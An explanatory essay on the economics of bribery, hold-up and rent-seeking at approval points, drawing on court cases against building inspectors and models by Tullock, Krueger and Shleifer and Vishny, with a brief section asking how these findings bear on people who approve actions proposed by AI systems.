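# Bribery, Hold-up and Rents at Approval Points, and the Case of Human Approval of AI Actions

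## When the power to approve can be sold

Many actions are lawful only after somebody has approved them, such as opening a restaurant, importing a machine for a factory or paying out a bank loan. The person or office that must agree is the approver, and the power to allow, delay or refuse the action is an approval right. Economists have written since at least the 1960s about what happens when approvers charge for their agreement. This work covers ordinary bribery, as well as the queues and compulsory permits that officials may keep in place because they earn money from them.

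At the Bureau of Fire Prevention, part of New York City's fire department, examiners review plans for fire alarms and for the systems that put out fires over restaurant stoves, and inspectors test the finished work. Many buildings cannot open until the bureau has approved both the plans and the work. The bureau generally took applications first come, first served. In April 2022, when it was short of staff and had a backlog from the pandemic, a fire alarm plan waited 13 to 16 weeks for review, and the inspection took about another eight weeks.

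The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment *United States of America v. Anthony Saccavino and Brian Cordasco* (2024) describes how two chiefs of the bureau sold places near the front of that line. A retired firefighter collected the money from customers and shared it with the chiefs. For one Brooklyn apartment building, the charge was $4,500 for the plan review, which took 16 days instead of the usual 8 to 10 weeks, and $2,720 to move the inspection from 16 November to 27 October.

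An official at a desk like this can make money by selling speed, selling approval, or threatening refusal. The New York chiefs sold speed, as did Wayne Inouye, Honolulu's former chief building inspector, who admitted taking over $100,000 between 2012 and 2017. Inouye said in court that plans from the architect who had paid the most "would've been approved anyway," according to Civil Beat's *Honolulu's Former Top Permit Inspector Pleads Guilty to Bribery* (2022).

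An official can also sell the approval itself. The Associated Press (2019) reported that a New Orleans building inspector pleaded guilty in a scheme to collect $65,000 from homeowners and contractors. In return, he failed to report violations or falsely claimed to have inspected buildings.

A threat to refuse approval works as long as the applicant believes it. A construction inspector in St. Johns County, Florida, threatened to report nonexistent code violations unless a businessman paid, according to WJCT's *Former St. Johns County Inspector Admits Extorting Money from Businessman*. Officials can also use threats to gain benefits other than cash. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former New York City Buildings Inspector Pleads Guilty to Extortion* describes an inspector who threatened contractors and owners to benefit a demolition company in which he was a silent partner.

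### Extortive and collusive bribes

These officials all had discretion, meaning they could decide a case either way without breaking a rule that someone could check. The New York chiefs had more of it in practice than on paper. Projects were queued in order, but City Hall officials sometimes asked the bureau to put certain ones first, including hospitals, restaurants and a luxury gym. The bureau often did, so one more request to speed up a project would hardly have stood out.

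They also had a rent to collect, meaning income above what it takes to get the work done. Here the rent exists because approvals are scarce or because the approver can withhold them. The $4,500 in Brooklyn was close to pure rent, because the city was already paying the examiner and the money changed only whose plan the examiner read first. Tanzi (1998), in *Corruption Around the World*, written when he ran the International Monetary Fund's fiscal department, traced such income to a kind of monopoly. When an applicant can get a permit from only one office, its officials can refuse it or delay a decision for months or years. Aidt (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Corruption*, a survey of the theory, adds that corruption also requires institutions weak enough to leave officials with a reason to exploit their discretion and the rents.

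An extortive bribe buys an approval to which the applicant was entitled anyway, while a collusive bribe buys one that the rules would have refused. An extortive bribe works like a tax on people who qualify. If a restaurant with a sound fire system has to pay one, the owner loses some money, but the customers are as safe as the rule was meant to make them. A collusive bribe lets a restaurant with an unsound system open, so the check fails to protect its customers, even though honest applicants still have to fill in the forms and wait.

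The distinction is less clear than this suggests, because extortion can also weaken a rule. Olken and Pande (2012), in *Corruption in Developing Countries*, give the example of a police officer who takes the same bribe from every driver, guilty or not, so that breaking the law costs the driver nothing extra. The same applies to permits. Suppose a fire system costs $30,000, an owner without one can buy approval for $10,000, and an owner who has one must still pay $2,000. Installing the system saves only $8,000 in bribes, so an owner who looks only at the money will leave it out. The difference between the two bribes gives owners a reason to comply, and an approver who demands bribes from qualified owners reduces that difference.

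Speed money, a payment for a faster decision, doesn't fit neatly into either category. Inouye's architect was apparently entitled to approval but not to a place ahead of other people, who bore some of the harm. Threats can be ambiguous too. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former City of Chicago Building Inspector Pleads Guilty to Soliciting Bribe*, an inspector who boasted in 2015 that he could shut down a renovation asked the owner for $300 "to keep my mouth shut." If the inspector had found a real violation, the money bought his silence about it, and both the public and the owner lost something.

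The two kinds of bribe also differ in who has a reason to report them. The Florida businessman went to the authorities and recorded his conversations with the inspector for them, but a contractor who has bought approval for bad work has every reason to stay quiet. *Why, for a Class of Bribes, the Act of Giving a Bribe* (Basu, 2011) proposed a way to encourage reporting of extortive bribes, which it called "harassment bribes". Basu was then chief economic adviser in India's finance ministry. Indian law at the time generally punished giver and taker alike, so both wanted to hide the bribe once it was paid. Under Basu's proposal, the giver of a harassment bribe would go unpunished and get the money back, while the taker's fine would double. The giver would then gain by reporting, and an official who foresaw this would not ask for a bribe.

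Basu himself recognized that a middleman who deals with the same officials every week has a reputation to protect and may keep quiet even with immunity, and that honest officials would face false accusations. He did not extend full immunity to people who give collusive bribes, because they get something they do not deserve.

### The lowest price an approver will take

Suppose an approver considers selling one decision. Let p be the chance of getting caught and L the resulting loss, which consists of the fine, the job, and the future wage premium (what the job would have paid in later years beyond the next-best job). The expected loss is p × L, so the approver does better to refuse any bribe below that amount. Let v be what the applicant gains from the decision, which is also the most the applicant will pay. A deal is possible whenever v is greater than p × L, and the price between the two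 depends on who bargains better.

If L is $400,000 and the chance of getting caught is 5%, the floor price is $20,000. If the chance is 1%, the floor price is $4,000. An applicant who stands to gain $10,000 can easily strike a deal at the lower price but not at the higher one, although the penalty is the same in both cases.

The meaning of v depends on what the approver is selling. If it is speed, v is the value of the weeks saved. If it is an undeserved yes, v is the profit from doing what the rules forbid, or the money saved by not installing a fire system. If the approver is making a threat, v is the damage the approver can do, so an extortionist partly chooses v.

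Economists have refined the condition in ways that matter more in some settings than others:

- Aidt assumes that a caught official never enjoys the bribe. The floor then rises to p × L / (1 − p), or about $21,050 and $4,040 in the two offices above. At low p this hardly matters.
- The applicant may face a penalty too. A $50,000 fine at a 5% risk takes $2,500 off what the applicant will offer, and keeping a deal secret uses up some of the money before it reaches the official.
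- Olken and Pande include a dishonesty cost, the price that an official's own conscience puts on taking money. It raises the floor, for some people beyond any likely bribe. They also warn that a job known for its bribes may attract the people whom dishonesty troubles least.

The New York case gives some idea of the size of L. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Second Former High-Ranking FDNY Official Sentenced To Prison* (2025), Saccavino made $57,000 from the scheme. He was sentenced to 36 months in prison, fined $150,000, and ordered to forfeit the $57,000. Three years of his salary as chief, about $263,000 a year, plus the fine come to roughly $940,000, not counting the harm of prison itself. At that level of loss, $57,000 is worth taking only if the chance of getting caught is below about 6%. Saccavino may have believed it was, or he may never have done the calculation. He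 was also 61 when sentenced, and if he would have retired soon anyway, the lost salary would be much smaller.

The Chicago demand is harder to explain as careful calculation. If L was close to $400,000, demanding $300 made sense only if the risk was below one in a thousand.

Long-running cases are weak evidence that p is low. Rudy Pada, a San Francisco plan checker, admitted taking more than $40,000 over 14 years to approve plans and speed up permits, according to Courthouse News' *Former San Francisco building inspector gets one-year sentence in bribery case* (2025). An official who runs a 5% risk every year has about an even chance of lasting 14 years, so Pada's 14 years are consistent with a modest yearly risk as well as a tiny one. Officials who never get caught leave no court record, so p is the least certain number in the condition.

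### Paying approvers more than they could earn elsewhere

An employer who wants fewer deals can try to raise p or raise L. Heavier fines raise L, but for Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, "the fundamental answer" was to "raise the salaries of enforcers above what they could get elsewhere" (quoted in Aidt). An inspector paid a large premium over the market wage loses that premium if dismissed, while one on the market wage can find another job just as good.

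*Corruption Lecture* (Olken, 2017) puts the required premium at b × (1 − p) / p, where b is the bribe and p is the chance of getting caught, assuming that an official who is caught loses the bribe and is dismissed but faces no other penalty. For a $20,000 bribe, the premium is $380,000, or 19 times the bribe, if p is 5%. It rises to $1.98 million if p is 1% and falls to $20,000 if p is 50%. High pay therefore works best when somebody is also checking, and is a poor substitute for checking.

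The employer can spread the premium over a career. For an official with 20 years left, $380,000 is $19,000 a year, ignoring interest. But the employer must pay it to every approver, including those who would never take a bribe and those who are never offered one. It also deters bribery less near the end of a career, when the official has few years of the premium left to lose.

Becker and Stigler proposed a scheme for both problems. New officials post a bond equal in value to the temptation to take bribes. They receive extra salary equal to the interest on the bond, and on retirement a pension worth as much as the bond. Anyone caught taking a bribe loses the job and the pension. In theory this costs the public little or nothing, and the employer can audit less by requiring a larger bond. In practice few applicants for an inspector's job can put up $380,000. Olken adds that a state holding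 large bonds would be tempted to fire people without cause.

Higher pay can also make the remaining bribes larger, because it raises the floor price. If L doubles from $400,000 to $800,000 at a 5% risk, the floor rises from $20,000 to $40,000. A deal worth $30,000 to the applicant no longer happens, but one worth $100,000 still does, possibly at a higher price. Tanzi therefore warned that better salaries might reduce the number of corrupt acts without reducing the total that people pay in bribes.

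The evidence on pay is thin and not very encouraging. Olken and Pande report a comparison of 31 low-income countries in which doubling government wages relative to manufacturing wages was associated with an improvement of only half a point on a corruption index from 0 to 6. The comparison cannot show that wages caused even that improvement, since countries that pay officials well differ in other ways. The New York chiefs each earned over $250,000 a year, which shows that a high salary alone does not guarantee honesty. Their case does not refute Becker and Stigler, whose argument concerns the gap between an official's pay and the pay in the next-best job.

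### People who approve the actions of AI systems

AI systems can now place orders, move money and change computer code on their own. An AI-initiated action is one that such a system proposes and would carry out itself if no approval were required. If firms or laws require a person to approve these actions, is that person in a position like the one in the fire bureau? The supplier waiting for the order or the borrower waiting for the loan would have a v, and the employee who signs off would have a p and an L. No study appears to have measured bribery among people in this position, so any answer has to be inferred from research and court cases on building inspectors, customs officers and other approvers.

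Each kind of that evidence can show different things. Economists can use models to work out what follows if approvers respond to money, but not how many approvers do. The history of licensing shows how a whole permit system worked over decades, but there is no otherwise identical country to compare it with. Country comparisons and firm surveys cover far more countries and firms, but they leave open whether slow procedures lead to bribery or corrupt officials slow the procedures down. Field researchers have counted actual payments, usually in one place and one trade. In a laboratory, researchers can change a single feature, such as adding a second approver, and measure its effect, though the sums are small and the participants know they are in an experiment. Reforms allow a comparison of before and after, provided not too much else changed at the same time. Criminal cases, including those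 of bribed bank staff, provide the most detail about how a deal worked and who paid whom, but only for the people who got caught.

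## Models of scarce approvals and the cost of competing for them

A place near the front of the New York fire bureau's line was worth money because the examiners could read only so many plans a week. A government creates the same kind of value deliberately when it fixes the number of licences. For example, a country might import radios that cost $20 each abroad, and people there would buy 1.4 million a year at that price. If the government licenses only 1 million imports a year, buyers bid the price at home up to $30. A licence to import one radio is then worth $10, and all the licences together are worth $10 million a year, which is the rent.

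Buyers lose another $2 million of benefit from the 400,000 radios that are no longer imported, which they valued at about $5 each above the import price on average. Economists used to count only this $2 million as a cost to the country, because the $10 million merely passed from buyers to licence holders. A tariff of $10 per radio would have cut imports by the same amount, but the $10 million would have gone to the treasury.

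### What people spend to win a rent

The losses from monopolies and tariffs came out tiny when counted this way. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, recalled a set of studies in which the two estimates for American monopolies were 0.07% and 0.01% of national product, and most estimates for tariffs in other countries were below 0.2%. These results were awkward for economists, who had been denouncing monopoly for decades. Harvey Leibenstein, who had collected the studies, suggested that protected firms became lax and let their costs rise. Tullock thought owners would want the extra profit too much to let that happen.

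Tullock published his own explanation in 1967 in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*. Suppose a firm can earn an extra $100 by shutting out its competitors, and shutting them out costs $99. The firm will do it and gain $1. An economist who looks only at profits will see hardly any monopoly, although the firm has used up $99 of labour and materials. Tullock was mainly interested in firms that spend the $99 on getting protection from the government. He compared them to thieves. The stolen money only changes hands, but the thief's time and tools and the victim's locks are resources used up. Two journals rejected the paper as wrong. A third rejected it in a letter signed by George Stigler, saying its ideas were already well known.

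If Tullock was right, the radio quota costs the country between $2 million and $12 million a year, depending on how much importers spend to get licences. The early papers imply the top figure because in them, as Higgins, Shughart and Tollison put it in *Free entry and efficient rent seeking*, people spend $1 to capture $1.

*The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (Posner, 1974) gives the assumptions behind this. Anyone can compete for the monopoly, and firms keep spending until another dollar would raise their expected winnings by only a dollar. If ten firms have equal chances at a monopoly worth $1 million, each spends $100,000. The winner looks very profitable and the losers' $900,000 is easy to miss, which Posner thought might be why such costs had escaped attention.

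### The contest model

In 1980 Tullock dropped the assumption that spending must equal the rent and treated the competition as a lottery, in which each rival's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, work through the mathematics. Let R be the rent, x what one rival spends and Y what all the others spend together. The rival expects to gain

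R × x / (x + Y) − x.

One more dollar of spending raises the expected prize by R × Y / (x + Y)², and the rival stops when that equals $1. If there are n identical rivals, Y is (n − 1)x, and solving for x gives

x = R(n − 1) / n², or R(n − 1) / n for all the rivals together.

With a rent of 100 and four rivals, each spends 18.75, for a total of 75. Each has a one-in-four chance of winning 100, so the expected gain is 25 − 18.75, or 6.25. No rival can do better by changing only its own spending. If the other three keep spending 18.75 each, cutting back to 10 lowers the fourth rival's expected gain to about 5.1, and going up to 30 lowers it to about 4.8.

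| Rivals for a rent of 100 | Each spends | All spend | Expected gain of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |

So Posner's assumption of full loss is roughly right when many rivals can enter, but it overstates the loss when there are few. The four rivals would have the same chances if each spent 1 instead of 18.75, but then any one of them could gain by spending more.

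How much rivals spend also depends on how the approver chooses. If the biggest spender always wins and the losers get nothing back, even two equal rivals will together spend the whole rent on average. Unequal rivals spend less. Suppose the licence is worth 100 to one firm and 40 to the other. The weaker firm will never spend more than 40, so the stronger one has no reason to either. In equilibrium, the stronger firm spends 20 on average and the weaker one 8, or 28 in total.

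Spending also falls when a whole industry lobbies for a benefit that all its members will share, because each member would rather leave the lobbying to the others. Hillman and Long report that Tullock himself came to doubt that people usually spend as much competing for a rent as it is worth, because he saw large rents but modest spending.

### Krueger's model of import licensing

Anne Krueger's *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974) gave rent-seeking its name. She had spent summers in countries such as Turkey, South Korea and India, often on American aid projects, and talked to business people there, according to Conversable Economist's *A Conversation with Anne Krueger* (2024). Her paper starts with how firms behave under different licensing rules.

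India gave manufacturers import licences in proportion to the size of their plant. This rule works like Tullock's lottery, with plant capacity in place of tickets. Suppose ten factories can each process 100 tons of imported steel a year, but the government licenses only 600 tons, so each factory gets 60 and leaves 40% of its plant idle. A licence for a ton is worth $10. An owner who doubles the plant now has 200 of the 1,100 tons of total capacity and gets 109 tons of steel. The extra 49 tons of licences are worth about $490 a year. If the new plant costs $270 a year, it is a good investment, even though the owner could not fill the old one. The other nine owners have the same incentive to expand. Once all ten have doubled their plants, each gets 60 tons again and 70% of total capacity is idle.

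Under another rule, importers of consumer goods received licences in proportion to what they applied for. New importers kept entering, and the trade soon had too many firms, each too small to run cheaply. Where officials decided case by case, firms paid for trips to the capital, moved their offices there, hired officials' relatives or paid bribes.

People spend less on competing for an approval when money can't help them qualify. Posner pointed to labour unions that kept wages high by admitting only white workers or members' sons. The rule was unjust, but it gave outsiders little reason to spend money on getting in. Krueger saw a similar dilemma for governments. Giving every licence to one importer would generally leave the country richer than letting many compete for them, but it would be open favouritism.

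Her formal model has only two jobs that produce anything, growing food and distributing imports, and the country pays for its imports with food. With invented numbers it works like this:

1. A farm worker grows 10 units of food a year. A distributor can handle 10 units of imports a year.
2. Under free trade anyone may become a distributor, so distributors earn the same as farm workers. They charge 1 unit of food for each import they handle.
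3. The government limits imports to 1,000 units, which takes 100 distributors. Imports are now scarce, the charge rises to 3, and each distributor earns 30.
4. Farm workers leave the land to try for licences. They keep leaving until the average income of everyone in the import trade, with or without a licence, is back down to 10. The trade earns 3,000 in total, so it draws 300 people, although 100 could do the work.
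5. The other 200 would have grown 2,000 units of food. The rent is also 2,000, since each of the 1,000 imports sells for 2 units more than it costs to distribute.

The country therefore loses what an equivalent tariff would have cost it, plus the value of the rent. This result depends on people valuing a one-in-three chance of earning 30 as much as a certain 10. If they were more cautious, fewer would leave the farms. The example also keeps the farm wage fixed, whereas Krueger let it rise as workers left. When the wage rises, the rent is somewhat larger than the value of the lost food.

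### How large were the rents?

Krueger estimated the rents in India in 1964 at 14.6 billion rupees, or 7.3% of national income. Import licences accounted for 10.3 billion of that. A government committee on corruption had stated that licences were worth 100% to 500% of their face value, but she conservatively used 75% of the value of all imports. She added 3 billion for goods such as steel and cement whose price or distribution the government controlled, and smaller sums for rationed bank credit, public investment and the railways. The railway figure consisted of commissions on purchases and small unofficial fees for each wagon. She left out investment licences because she had no basis for estimating their rents.

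The estimate depends a good deal on the value assumed for an import licence. At 100% of face value, the bottom of the committee's range, the total would have been about 9% of national income. At 500%, it would have been 36%, which is hard to believe.

The Turkish estimate, for 1968, uses actual prices for a sample of goods that made up about 10% of imports. These goods cost 547 million lira on arrival and 1,443 million after duties and other charges, and they sold wholesale for 3,568 million. Krueger allowed wholesalers a 50% markup for their normal costs and attributed the remaining 1,404 million, more than two and a half times what the goods cost on arrival, to the licences. Imports were 6% of national income, so if the rest were like the sample, import licences were worth about 15% of national product. If wholesalers needed a 100% markup, the figure falls to about 7.5%.

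Both numbers measure what the licences were worth, not what people spent to get them. Krueger wrote that they could serve as estimates of the waste "if one believes that there is competition for the rents," and she thought it would be surprising if nobody competed for prizes that large. Her guess is reasonable, but she had no data on the spending and doubted that anyone could collect it. The waste was about 5.5% of national income if Indian firms behaved like the four equal rivals above, and about 2% if they behaved like the two unequal ones.

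### When the money goes to an official

Some of the spending is a transfer rather than waste. When a firm pays an official $10,000 for a licence, the official gains what the firm loses, whereas spending the same amount on idle plant uses up steel and labour. Khan (2000), in *Rent-Seeking as Process*, therefore objects that the standard model shows how much people spend on rent-seeking, not how much society loses from it.

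Posner and Krueger both expected the waste to reappear as competition for the posts that bring in bribes. Krueger described graduates who took extra years of education to qualify for government jobs and then stayed unemployed while they tried to get one. She needed to assume only that the possible income drew more applicants than there were posts, not that every official was corrupt.

*Hierarchical Structure and the Social Costs of Bribes and Transfers* (Hillman and Katz, 1987) extended this to offices where junior officials pass part of their bribes up to their superiors, so that people compete for the money at each level. Suppose importers spend all of a rent of 100 competing for it, 20 on real resources and 80 on bribes. The junior posts are then worth 80. If candidates spend 80 to get those posts, split in the same proportions, they use up 16 in real resources and pay 64 to the officials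 who appoint them. At a third level, people use up another 12.8. The total waste has then grown from 20 to 48.8, and the remaining 51.2 goes to whoever is at the top.

The argument holds only if people can win posts by spending. If the government fills posts by lot, or if nobody expected the bribes when choosing a career, the bribes remain a transfer. Aidt finds in *Rent seeking and the economics of corruption* that most theoretical work on corruption has overlooked the resources people spend seeking rents, and so understates the losses from corruption.

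Rent-seeking can also leave a country better off. In 1982 Jagdish Bhagwati grouped lobbying, smuggling and similar pursuits as "directly unproductive, profit-seeking" activities. He modelled a case in which people spend money to get a harmful restriction removed. If importers who cannot get licences to import radios spend $1 million on a campaign that ends the quota, they produce nothing, but the country saves at least $2 million a year.

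Khan goes further and argues that the kind of rent people win matters more than how much they spend competing for it. South Korea had plenty of corruption during its years of fast growth, but in Khan's account the rents there included subsidies that helped firms learn new industries. Similar subsidies in the Indian subcontinent, Khan argues, often went to firms that never became efficient. The argument is plausible, but Khan's view that the costs of rent-seeking differed little between these countries is hard to check because nobody can observe most of the spending.

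These models imply that firms will build idle plant if plant earns them licences, and an economist can test this by counting the idle plant. Even with the models, an economist cannot tell from the rent alone how many rivals competed for it or how officials chose between them. The models also assume a fixed number of licences. An office that must approve everyone who qualifies has nothing scarce to award unless places in its queue are limited, as at the fire bureau. How much its officials can charge for approval depends on whether the applicant can go to another office and how many other approvals the project needs.

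## Models of one, several and rival approvers

Suppose a builder needs signatures from three officials, each of whom sets a bribe without regard to what the others charge. The builder will probably pay more than if one boss collected for all three. If several offices could each give the same signature, the bribe might fall almost to nothing. Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Corruption*, explained both results with one model, which economists have used ever since to study how a government's organisation affects bribery.

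The official in the model sells something the government provides for a fee, such as a passport or an import licence. No superior will punish the official for turning applicants away, so the official can set prices as a monopolist would.

### Bribes with and without theft from the state

Suppose 1,000 people a year want a licence, and its value to them ranges evenly from $0 to $1,000. Then 700 of them will buy it at a total price of $300, and 400 will at $600. The government's fee is $200.

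In what Shleifer and Vishny call corruption without theft, the official passes the fee on to the treasury and keeps only the bribe. The official makes the most, $160,000, by charging a bribe of $400. Applicants then pay $600 each, including the $200 fee, and 400 of them get licences, so the treasury gets $80,000. With an honest official, 800 people would have got licences and the treasury would have got $160,000.

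In corruption with theft, the official issues the licence off the books and keeps the whole payment. The official's most profitable price is then $500, which brings in $250,000 from 500 applicants. Each applicant pays $100 less than they would have without the theft. If the fee were $700, applicants would pay less than the fee. A customs officer who lets a container through for half the duty is committing this kind of theft.

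Applicants have a reason to report an official who adds a bribe to the fee, but not one who steals the fee and splits it with them. Theft also spreads, because an importer who pays half the duty can undersell one who pays all of it. Shleifer and Vishny therefore wanted governments to begin by keeping accounts good enough to prevent theft. Bribes would then add to what applicants pay, and more applicants would complain.

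### Several approvals that the applicant needs together

In the next model, there is no fee and each applicant needs approvals from several officials. The approvals are complementary, meaning each is worthless without the others. If P is the total of all the bribes, the number of applicants who go ahead is q = 1 − P, with both applicants and dollars counted in thousands.

1. A coordinated collector, who sets one price for all the approvals, earns P(1 − P). This is highest when P is 1/2.
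2. An independent approver controls only one bribe, b. If the others charge B between them, this approver earns b(1 − B − b), which is highest when b = (1 − B)/2.
3. With n approvers in the same position, B is (n − 1)b. Solving for b gives b = 1/(n + 1).
4. The applicant pays n/(n + 1) in total, and 1/(n + 1) of the applicants go ahead.

A coordinated collector charges $500, 500 applicants go ahead, and the bribes come to $250,000. Three independent officials charge $250 each, or $750 in total, which only 250 applicants will pay, so the officials collect $187,500 between them. No official can earn more by changing their bribe alone. If one moves to $200 or $300 while the other two stay at $250, that official's income falls from $62,500 to $60,000.

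| Approvers | Each charges | Applicant pays | Applicants who go ahead | Bribes collected | Gain left to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, or several coordinated | – | $500 | 500 | $250,000 | $125,000 |
| 3 independent | $250 | $750 | 250 | $187,500 | $31,250 |
| 4 independent | $200 | $800 | 200 | $160,000 | $20,000 |
| 9 independent | $100 | $900 | 100 | $90,000 | $5,000 |
| 19 independent | $50 | $950 | 50 | $47,500 | $1,250 |

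Officials who set their bribes independently end up with less money than if they coordinated, because each ignores the losses that a higher price causes the others. Suppose the three agree to split a $500 total, about $167 each, and one of them then asks for $100 more. A hundred applicants give up, but the official who broke the agreement still gains about $23,300, since the remaining 400 each pay that official $267. The other two lose about $33,300 between them, because they have 100 fewer customers at the same price. A coordinated collector would count that loss and keep the total at $500.

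Adding approvals makes this worse. An official who invents a fourth approval earns $40,000 from it, while the combined income of the original three falls from $187,500 to $120,000. If any official can do this, the number of approvals keeps growing, the total price approaches $1,000, and almost nobody goes ahead. Officials therefore have a motive to create red tape (steps and delays that don't serve the rule's purpose), even when a new step costs their colleagues more than it brings in. Shleifer and Vishny concluded that corruption is especially bad under weak governments that cannot control their own agencies. One of their examples was Russia after communism, where a foreign investor had to bribe several ministries, local authorities and others separately. Under Soviet rule, the Communist Party had kept officials from asking for too much.

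The table also shows why the total paid in bribes is a poor measure of the damage. By that measure, nine independent officials are less corrupt than one coordinated collector, although they block four-fifths of the projects that the collector would let through.

People who cannot take each other to court over a broken agreement find it hard to coordinate. Some do on a small scale, as at New York's fire bureau, where one retired firefighter collected payments for both faster plan reviews and faster inspections. Such a collector earns more from a building that needs both if neither price is so high that the owner gives up.

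The model assumes that officials cannot tell which applicants could pay more. If they could, a single official would charge each applicant almost the full value of the approval, and nearly all 1,000 would go ahead but keep little of that value. The model also assumes that applicants know every price before they pay the first one. The arithmetic leaves out the floor price set by the risk of getting caught. If that floor is $100 for each of the three officials, each charges $275 instead of $250, and only 175 applicants go ahead. Economists have since tested the main prediction on the payments that truck drivers make at checkpoints on Indonesian roads.

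### Cournot's brass and the Moscow storefronts

The mathematics is much older than the work on corruption. Cournot's *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838) imagined that one monopolist owned all the copper and another all the zinc, that neither metal had any use except to make brass, and that production cost nothing. Let F(p) be the amount of brass that people buy at price p, and F′(p) the rate at which this changes as the price rises. If the two monopolists merged, they would choose the price at which

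F(p) + pF′(p) = 0.

With n separate monopolists, each selling one necessary ingredient, the condition becomes

F(p) + pF′(p)/n = 0.

If F(p) = 1 − p, then F′(p) = −1 and the two prices are 1/2 and n/(n + 1), the same as for the officials. When sellers of complements merge, the price falls and both they and their customers gain, whereas a merger between sellers of the same article raises the price. Cournot called this difference from ordinary competition "very remarkable". Merger guidelines call a related incentive the "Cournot effect", according to *Introduction to Chapters VII and IX of Augustin Cournot's Researches*. A firm that merges with the maker of a complementary product may cut its prices because it now gains from the other product's extra sales.

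Cournot also found that the copper and zinc monopolists earn the same, however little zinc the brass contains. Likewise, the importance of a permit does not affect how much an official can charge for it. The official who approves a restaurant's sign can charge as much as the one who checks its fire system, because the owner needs both approvals to open.

Heller (1998) brought the idea into law to explain why so many shops in Moscow stood empty while the kiosks on the pavement in front were full of goods. In a commons, such as a fishery, many people may use a resource and nobody can keep the others out, so they overuse it. In what Heller called an anticommons, too many people can each keep everyone else out, so hardly anybody uses the resource. Anyone who wanted to open a shop in Moscow needed the consent of several bodies. Claeys argues in *Exclusion and Exclusivity in Gridlock* that Heller's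 later book on the subject treats property too narrowly as a right to exclude others, and that this leads to errors, including about the Moscow storefronts.

*Symmetric Tragedies* (Buchanan and Yoon, 2000) shows that the same logic applies outside Moscow, using the example of a vacant lot beside a village, where people can park instead of leaving their cars a mile away. If parking is free, drivers crowd in until the lot is no better than parking a mile away. If one person sells green permits, another sells red ones, and a driver must have both, each seller charges a third of the most that any driver would pay, and the lot fills to only a third of the free-parking level. Together the sellers earn 11% less than a single owner would. If instead each could let cars in but could not keep the other's cars out, the lot would fill to two thirds of the free-parking level, and they would again earn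 11% less than a single owner.

A single owner who charges for entry to a parking lot benefits everyone, because parked cars get in each other's way. Permits don't have this problem, since giving one to another qualified applicant crowds nobody out. In the example of the 1,000 applicants, the projects are worth $500,000 if nobody pays a bribe. They are worth a quarter less, $375,000, with one coordinated collector, and only $218,750 with three independent officials.

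Buchanan and Yoon had also heard about an entrepreneur who wanted to build a resort in Sardinia and needed permits from the tourist board, a hotel and restaurant agency and the wildlife agency, among others. They admitted that their model only partly fits such cases. Officials may not be trying to make money, and the law may allow them to refuse only for a stated reason. An official who opposes the resort might turn down any sum. The model also treats every project as worth having, but some of the projects these agencies stop would have done more harm than good.

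### Rival offices that issue the same approval

Suppose three offices can each issue the licence, and an applicant needs it from only one. If the official in each office charges $500, each gets a third of the 500 applicants and makes about $83,000. An official who cuts the price to $490 gets all 510 people willing to pay that and makes $249,900. The others then have to cut their prices too, until the bribe is close to the lowest that any of them would take. Shleifer and Vishny gave the example of American passports, which people can get at more than one office. They recommended rival offices for each approval a project needs.

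Susan Rose-Ackerman proposed overlapping offices in a 1978 book and repeated the argument in *Corruption and Good Governance* (1997), written for the United Nations Development Programme. Qualified applicants who are asked for a bribe can apply to another office, so they will pay no more than the second application would cost. If that application takes $50 worth of time and travel, officials can still collect bribes of up to $50.

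A few honest officials can reduce bribery a great deal. Qualified applicants go to them, so corrupt officials earn less. Some corrupt officials then decide that bribes are no longer worth the risk and stop taking them, which reduces what the rest can earn even further. But this works only if the honest offices have room. If 1,000 people apply and the two honest offices can handle 100 each, the other 800 still have to deal with officials who want bribes.

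Rivalry between approvers does not remove a rent that comes from a fixed quota. Somebody will still collect the $10 that each radio import licence is worth, however many offices hand out the licences. Rose-Ackerman limited the proposal to permits that the government can give to everyone who qualifies.

Bardhan (1997), in *Corruption and Development*, also warned that competition may make some officials lazy, because applicants who are tired of waiting go elsewhere instead of complaining to a superior. Competition may also increase theft. In the earlier example with the $200 fee, rivals who must hand over the fee charge little more than $200, about 800 people get licences, and the treasury receives $160,000. But if rivals can steal the fee, they will undercut each other below $200, and the treasury gets nothing.

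### Applicants whom the rules would refuse

The bribes so far have all been extortive, and rivalry looks much worse when they are collusive. Suppose each official has a 10% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. With one office, an unqualified applicant has a 10% chance of finding someone to bribe. With ten rival offices, the chance that at least one official is corrupt is 65%. If the applicant instead needs three different officials to approve the same thing, the chance that all three are corrupt is 0.1%. In practice corrupt officials often learn from each other, so the protection is weaker, but each extra check still gives an honest official a chance to refuse.

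Prices work in the same direction. Take 1,000 restaurant owners who have not installed a fire system, and who would save anything from $0 to $30,000 by leaving it out, spread evenly. If no official will risk approving such a restaurant for less than $4,000:

- One corrupt official with no rivals charges $17,000, and 433 owners pay to go without the system.
- Two corrupt rivals push the price down to about $4,000, and 867 owners pay.
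- Three corrupt officials who must all approve, and who set their bribes independently, charge $8,500 each. Only 150 owners pay the total of $25,500.

Here the high total price keeps unsafe restaurants closed, whereas with extortive bribes it stops good projects. The effect of an honest rival also differs, because if one of the two corrupt rivals becomes honest, the other can raise the price from $4,000 to $17,000. Fewer owners will pay, but the remaining corrupt official earns far more from those who do. UNDP warns that this can tempt other officials to become corrupt.

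Whether rivalry weakens the rule overall is less clear, because that also depends on how many owners choose to comply. An owner who has installed the system can walk away from an official who demands money, and so keeps more of the benefit of complying, but an owner who has not installed it can also shop around. Drugov (2010), in *Competition in bureaucracy and corruption*, modelled both effects, with firms that can invest in reducing the harm they do and corrupt officials who will license any firm for a bribe. Competition between officials gave firms more reason to invest, but once firms had decided whether to invest, a single official was better at licensing the right ones. A government that mostly fears extortion should therefore lean towards rival offices. If an undeserved approval could kill people, several independent checks are probably worth the extra bribes and delay, at least where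 most officials are honest. Researchers have begun to test the effect of a second or rival approver in laboratory experiments.

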